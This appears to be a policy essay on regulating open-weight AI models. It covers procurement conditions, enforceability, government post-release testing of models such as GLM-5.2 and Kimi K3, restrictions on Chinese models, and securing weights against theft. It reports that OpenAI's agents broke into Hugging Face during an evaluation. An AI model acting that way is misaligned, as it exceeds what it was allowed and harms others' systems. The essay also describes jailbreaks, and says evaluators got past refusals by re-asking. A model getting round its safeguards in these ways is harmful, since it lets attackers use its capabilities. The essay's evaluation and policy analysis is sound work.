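
A government needs little new law to set conditions for its own purchases. It can refuse to buy any product that contains an untested model, and require its contractors to do the same. Just Security cites NIST's SP 800-171, which began as guidance on protecting sensitive information and became a contractual condition for defence contractors. Testing standards could become contractual conditions in the same way. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI before agencies buy it.

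Federal purchasing rules affect many companies that want government contracts, and some of them would probably apply the same standard to all their products. The rules don't affect criminals, who don't bid for these contracts, and a subcontractor might still hide or overlook an untested model.

#### File-sharing networks

BitTorrent has no central operator to regulate. Each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A government could prosecute the first uploader, if it can find them, and order search engines or internet providers to block sites that link to the file. New links usually appear soon afterwards.

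A rule could go further and make it a crime to possess a model that failed testing, which would give the police someone to charge. Safety researchers, and companies that had downloaded the model before it failed, would also become offenders unless the law exempted them.

### The claim that a mandate is unenforceable

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. "Minutes" is a slight exaggeration for the largest models, since 753 GB takes about 100 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, but a day is still enough time for copies to spread before a ban takes effect.

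MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that some people still obtain, including guns and child sexual abuse material. Most people who want a model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, and American law can reach both. A ban would drive models that fail testing underground, where ordinary users would find them unattractive. In his view, the real enforcement gap is offshore, and only international cooperation can close it.

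The comparison with abuse material is imperfect. Possessing such material is illegal almost everywhere and it has no legitimate commercial use, so police and platforms cooperate readily. A language model that is good at hacking is also useful for ordinary programming, and many countries would see no reason to ban it.

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose that 10,000 people (an invented figure) would misuse a certain model, and that the government acts through model hosts and cloud providers.

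| Group | People | Expected harm from each | Share that the ban stops | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 9,000 | $1,000 | 80% | $7.2 million |
| Skilled attackers | 1,000 | $100,000 | 10% | $10 million |

The ban stops 7,300 people, or 73% of the total, but it prevents only $17.2 million of a possible $109 million in harm, about 16%. MacCarthy can point to the first percentage and Peng to the second. If the danger comes mainly from skilled groups, as it probably does in serious cybercrime, hosts and cloud providers can do little. They could do far more if the worry is that a model makes unskilled people dangerous, the usual fear in biology, because the casual group would then account for more of the harm.

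Peng's argument also concerns copies that are already public. A duty to test applies before release, and a company like Amazon would obey it because it has customers and assets to protect. If the duty were enforced only against American developers, the careful ones would bear a burden that foreign developers escape. That is a reason to apply the same rule to every model that American hosts list or American clouds sell.

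### What governments learn by testing after release

Governments have learned most of what they know about foreign open-weight models by testing them after release. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers, so it could test the model without Z.ai's cooperation. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
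|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building working attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

In ExploitBench, each model received 41 flawed versions of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch for each flaw, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. CAISI ran the closed models without their separate filters, so the table compares the models' abilities rather than what the public can get from each service.

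GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's refusals. But it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, during sessions of up to 300 steps. It seems to refuse based on malicious wording more than on the work itself. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured how much detail the answers contained but did not check whether they were correct.

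CAISI had found weaker refusals in September 2025, when DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The two sets of tests used different requests, so comparing them can't show exactly how much Chinese safeguards improved.

In the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi also got further in the simulated corporate network described earlier, where GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11 on average. Kimi completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so a success there shows a threat to small, badly protected networks but is weak evidence of a threat to a well-run bank.

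AISI gave each model five attempts at its own set of 70 hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when a task required reverse-engineering software, and AISI got past this by asking again. AISI thinks its scores slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI likewise left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. Neither body gave the models the worst-case training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so both sets of scores are low estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

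The speed of CAISI's evaluations has varied widely. CAISI says it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model was released. It published its GLM-5.2 results on 17 July 2026, 31 days after the weights came out and nine days after it finished the work. The former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department who wrote the Just Security article saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which was early enough to affect the release, but no one had the power to stop it.

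Testing a model after its release can't recall copies, but the results help defenders decide which systems to fix first. They also give hosts, cloud providers and buyers a reason to drop the model, or some assurance that they can keep it, and provide a baseline for judging the marginal risk of later models. Developers release models in series, so a regulator with authority over Z.ai could have used the results for GLM-5.2 to set conditions for GLM-5.3. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as it is now called, is also responsible for looking for backdoors in foreign systems, though all its agreements with developers remain voluntary.

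### The dispute over restricting Chinese models

The House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation that drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The two Republican chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies kept buying because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

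Their recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, and a standard for tracing where models come from. Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that they also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A milder bill that Congress took up in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

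The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. The chairmen expect that replacing a model could take months of work, whereas replacing the telephone equipment took years. A model that runs on American machines doesn't have to send any data to China. But the chairmen are right that a phone mast is easier to find than a renamed model inside another company's product.

Amodei objects that bans on American businesses miss the people who would misuse the models. The evidence in the chairmen's own report tends to support him. It describes break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for American federal contractors would not have affected that attacker. A rule for cloud providers might have helped if the attacker had rented American machines. DeepSeek itself could have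 closed the account if the tool had used DeepSeek's own service.

But the committees are also concerned about harm to businesses that use the models, which Amodei's objection doesn't address. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Limits on use in power stations or government networks are a sensible response to this kind of risk. They would protect the buyer, while a testing mandate is mainly meant to protect third parties, so a government could want both.

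The Just Security article proposes testing the models first, then writing standards based on the results, and then restricting the models that fail. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It suggests imposing the restrictions under the Commerce Department's existing powers over foreign information technology. The department used these powers in 2024 to ban the products of one Russian company, Kaspersky, and in 2025 to ban a whole category of technology in Chinese and Russian connected cars. It could also use them to forbid American companies to host particular Chinese models.

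Testing first is the better order, but its value depends on what the tests measure. The article would include a model's agreement with Chinese government positions, such as denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Buyers may well want to know about that, but blocking a model for the views it expresses would raise a much harder free-speech problem than blocking it for breaking into a network. The Kaspersky and car rules also depended on a product's country of origin. Under a similar rule for AI models, if an American company retrained a Chinese model, officials would have to decide whose product it was. A capability test avoids that question.

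American officials were still negotiating restrictions in August, separately from the voluntary review. One person who spoke to Axios called them "an access and procurement fight".

### What China asks of its developers

China regulates public AI services more closely than the United States does. Its *Interim Measures* of 2023 apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected abilities.

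A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. To pass under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The duty comes from offering a service to people in China, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that only uploads weights. Companies like Z.ai and Moonshot also run public chatbots, however, and must go through the process for those. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals that the tests measure.

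The standards committee TC260, which wrote the pass marks, also publishes an AI safety framework with less binding guidance for open releases. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. It recommends these steps but doesn't make them a condition of release.

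China has people who could run more demanding tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance. The benchmark's 2026 round includes a test of how independently AI can write code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the Chinese government has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Its motive would presumably be strategic, but it could use the same power to forbid uploads of models that had failed a test.

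### Prospects for an agreement

Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that testing has to include China. The United States and China have a short record of talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that new talks on AI safety would begin in September. He thought cooperation would last if it stayed narrow and technical, and noted that the two countries already work together against online child abuse and scam centres. He wrote before the talks, so he could only anticipate what they might cover.

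An agreement on biology is more promising than one on hacking, because each government wants hacking ability for itself. A modest agreement could commit each side to test its own developers' models against the same limit on biological capabilities before any weights become public.

Open weights would make such an agreement easier to check than most arms control agreements. Once a developer publishes a model, the other country can download it and repeat the tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. These checks would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but a government that expects to get caught has less reason to falsify a result. Neither the checks nor a mandate that applies at release would cover secret models. Amodei fears that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in private and gives only to its army and security services.

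MacCarthy also thinks the United States weakens its negotiating position with China by exempting open models from review. If access to the American market depended on passing a test, Chinese companies would want their government to agree on one. At present, American negotiators would be asking China for a rule that the United States doesn't apply at home.

### Keeping weights from leaking

Controls on release come too late for a model that has already leaked. The developer of a closed model may have tested it thoroughly, but with filters and account bans in place, which don't apply to someone running stolen weights. A law could require developers to protect weights and to test models before they are worth stealing.

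The security measures are mostly familiar ones. A developer can limit the number of employees who can copy the weights, require two people to approve a transfer, and keep the files encrypted when nobody is using them. It can also slow down the connection out of the building. A thief copying 753 GB at one gigabit per second needs less than two hours, but at ten megabits per second the same theft takes

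753 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 602,000 seconds

or about seven days, which gives the security team a fair chance to notice. Compressing the weights first would halve the time. RAND's 2024 report on the subject describes five levels of protection, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the best-resourced governments. Requiring the highest level from every developer would be unrealistic. A regulator could match the level to the model's score in a worst-case test.

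An open-weight developer needs to protect its weights only until release, but especially during testing. Mistral's Miqu model leaked through an early customer, and a testing mandate would send unreleased weights to more outsiders. Evaluators could work on the developer's own machines, or each could receive a copy with a different watermark so that the developer could trace a leak. Mistral's watermark didn't prevent the Miqu leak, and skilled people can remove watermarks.

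Testing before internal use would also address the damage a model can do before release. Companies use new models on their own code and research before selling them, and a model with tools can cause harm during that period, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A stricter law could require a short test for dangerous abilities before employees give a model access to tools or the internet, and the full worst-case test before anyone outside the company receives the weights.

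The early results would also help after a theft. If a developer had to report stolen weights within a day or so, officials could look up what the model could do without its safeguards and warn the right defenders. The developer could also give hosts the fingerprints of the stolen files. When LLaMA leaked, Meta had published benchmark scores and measurements of bias, but nobody had reported what a hostile user could make the model do.
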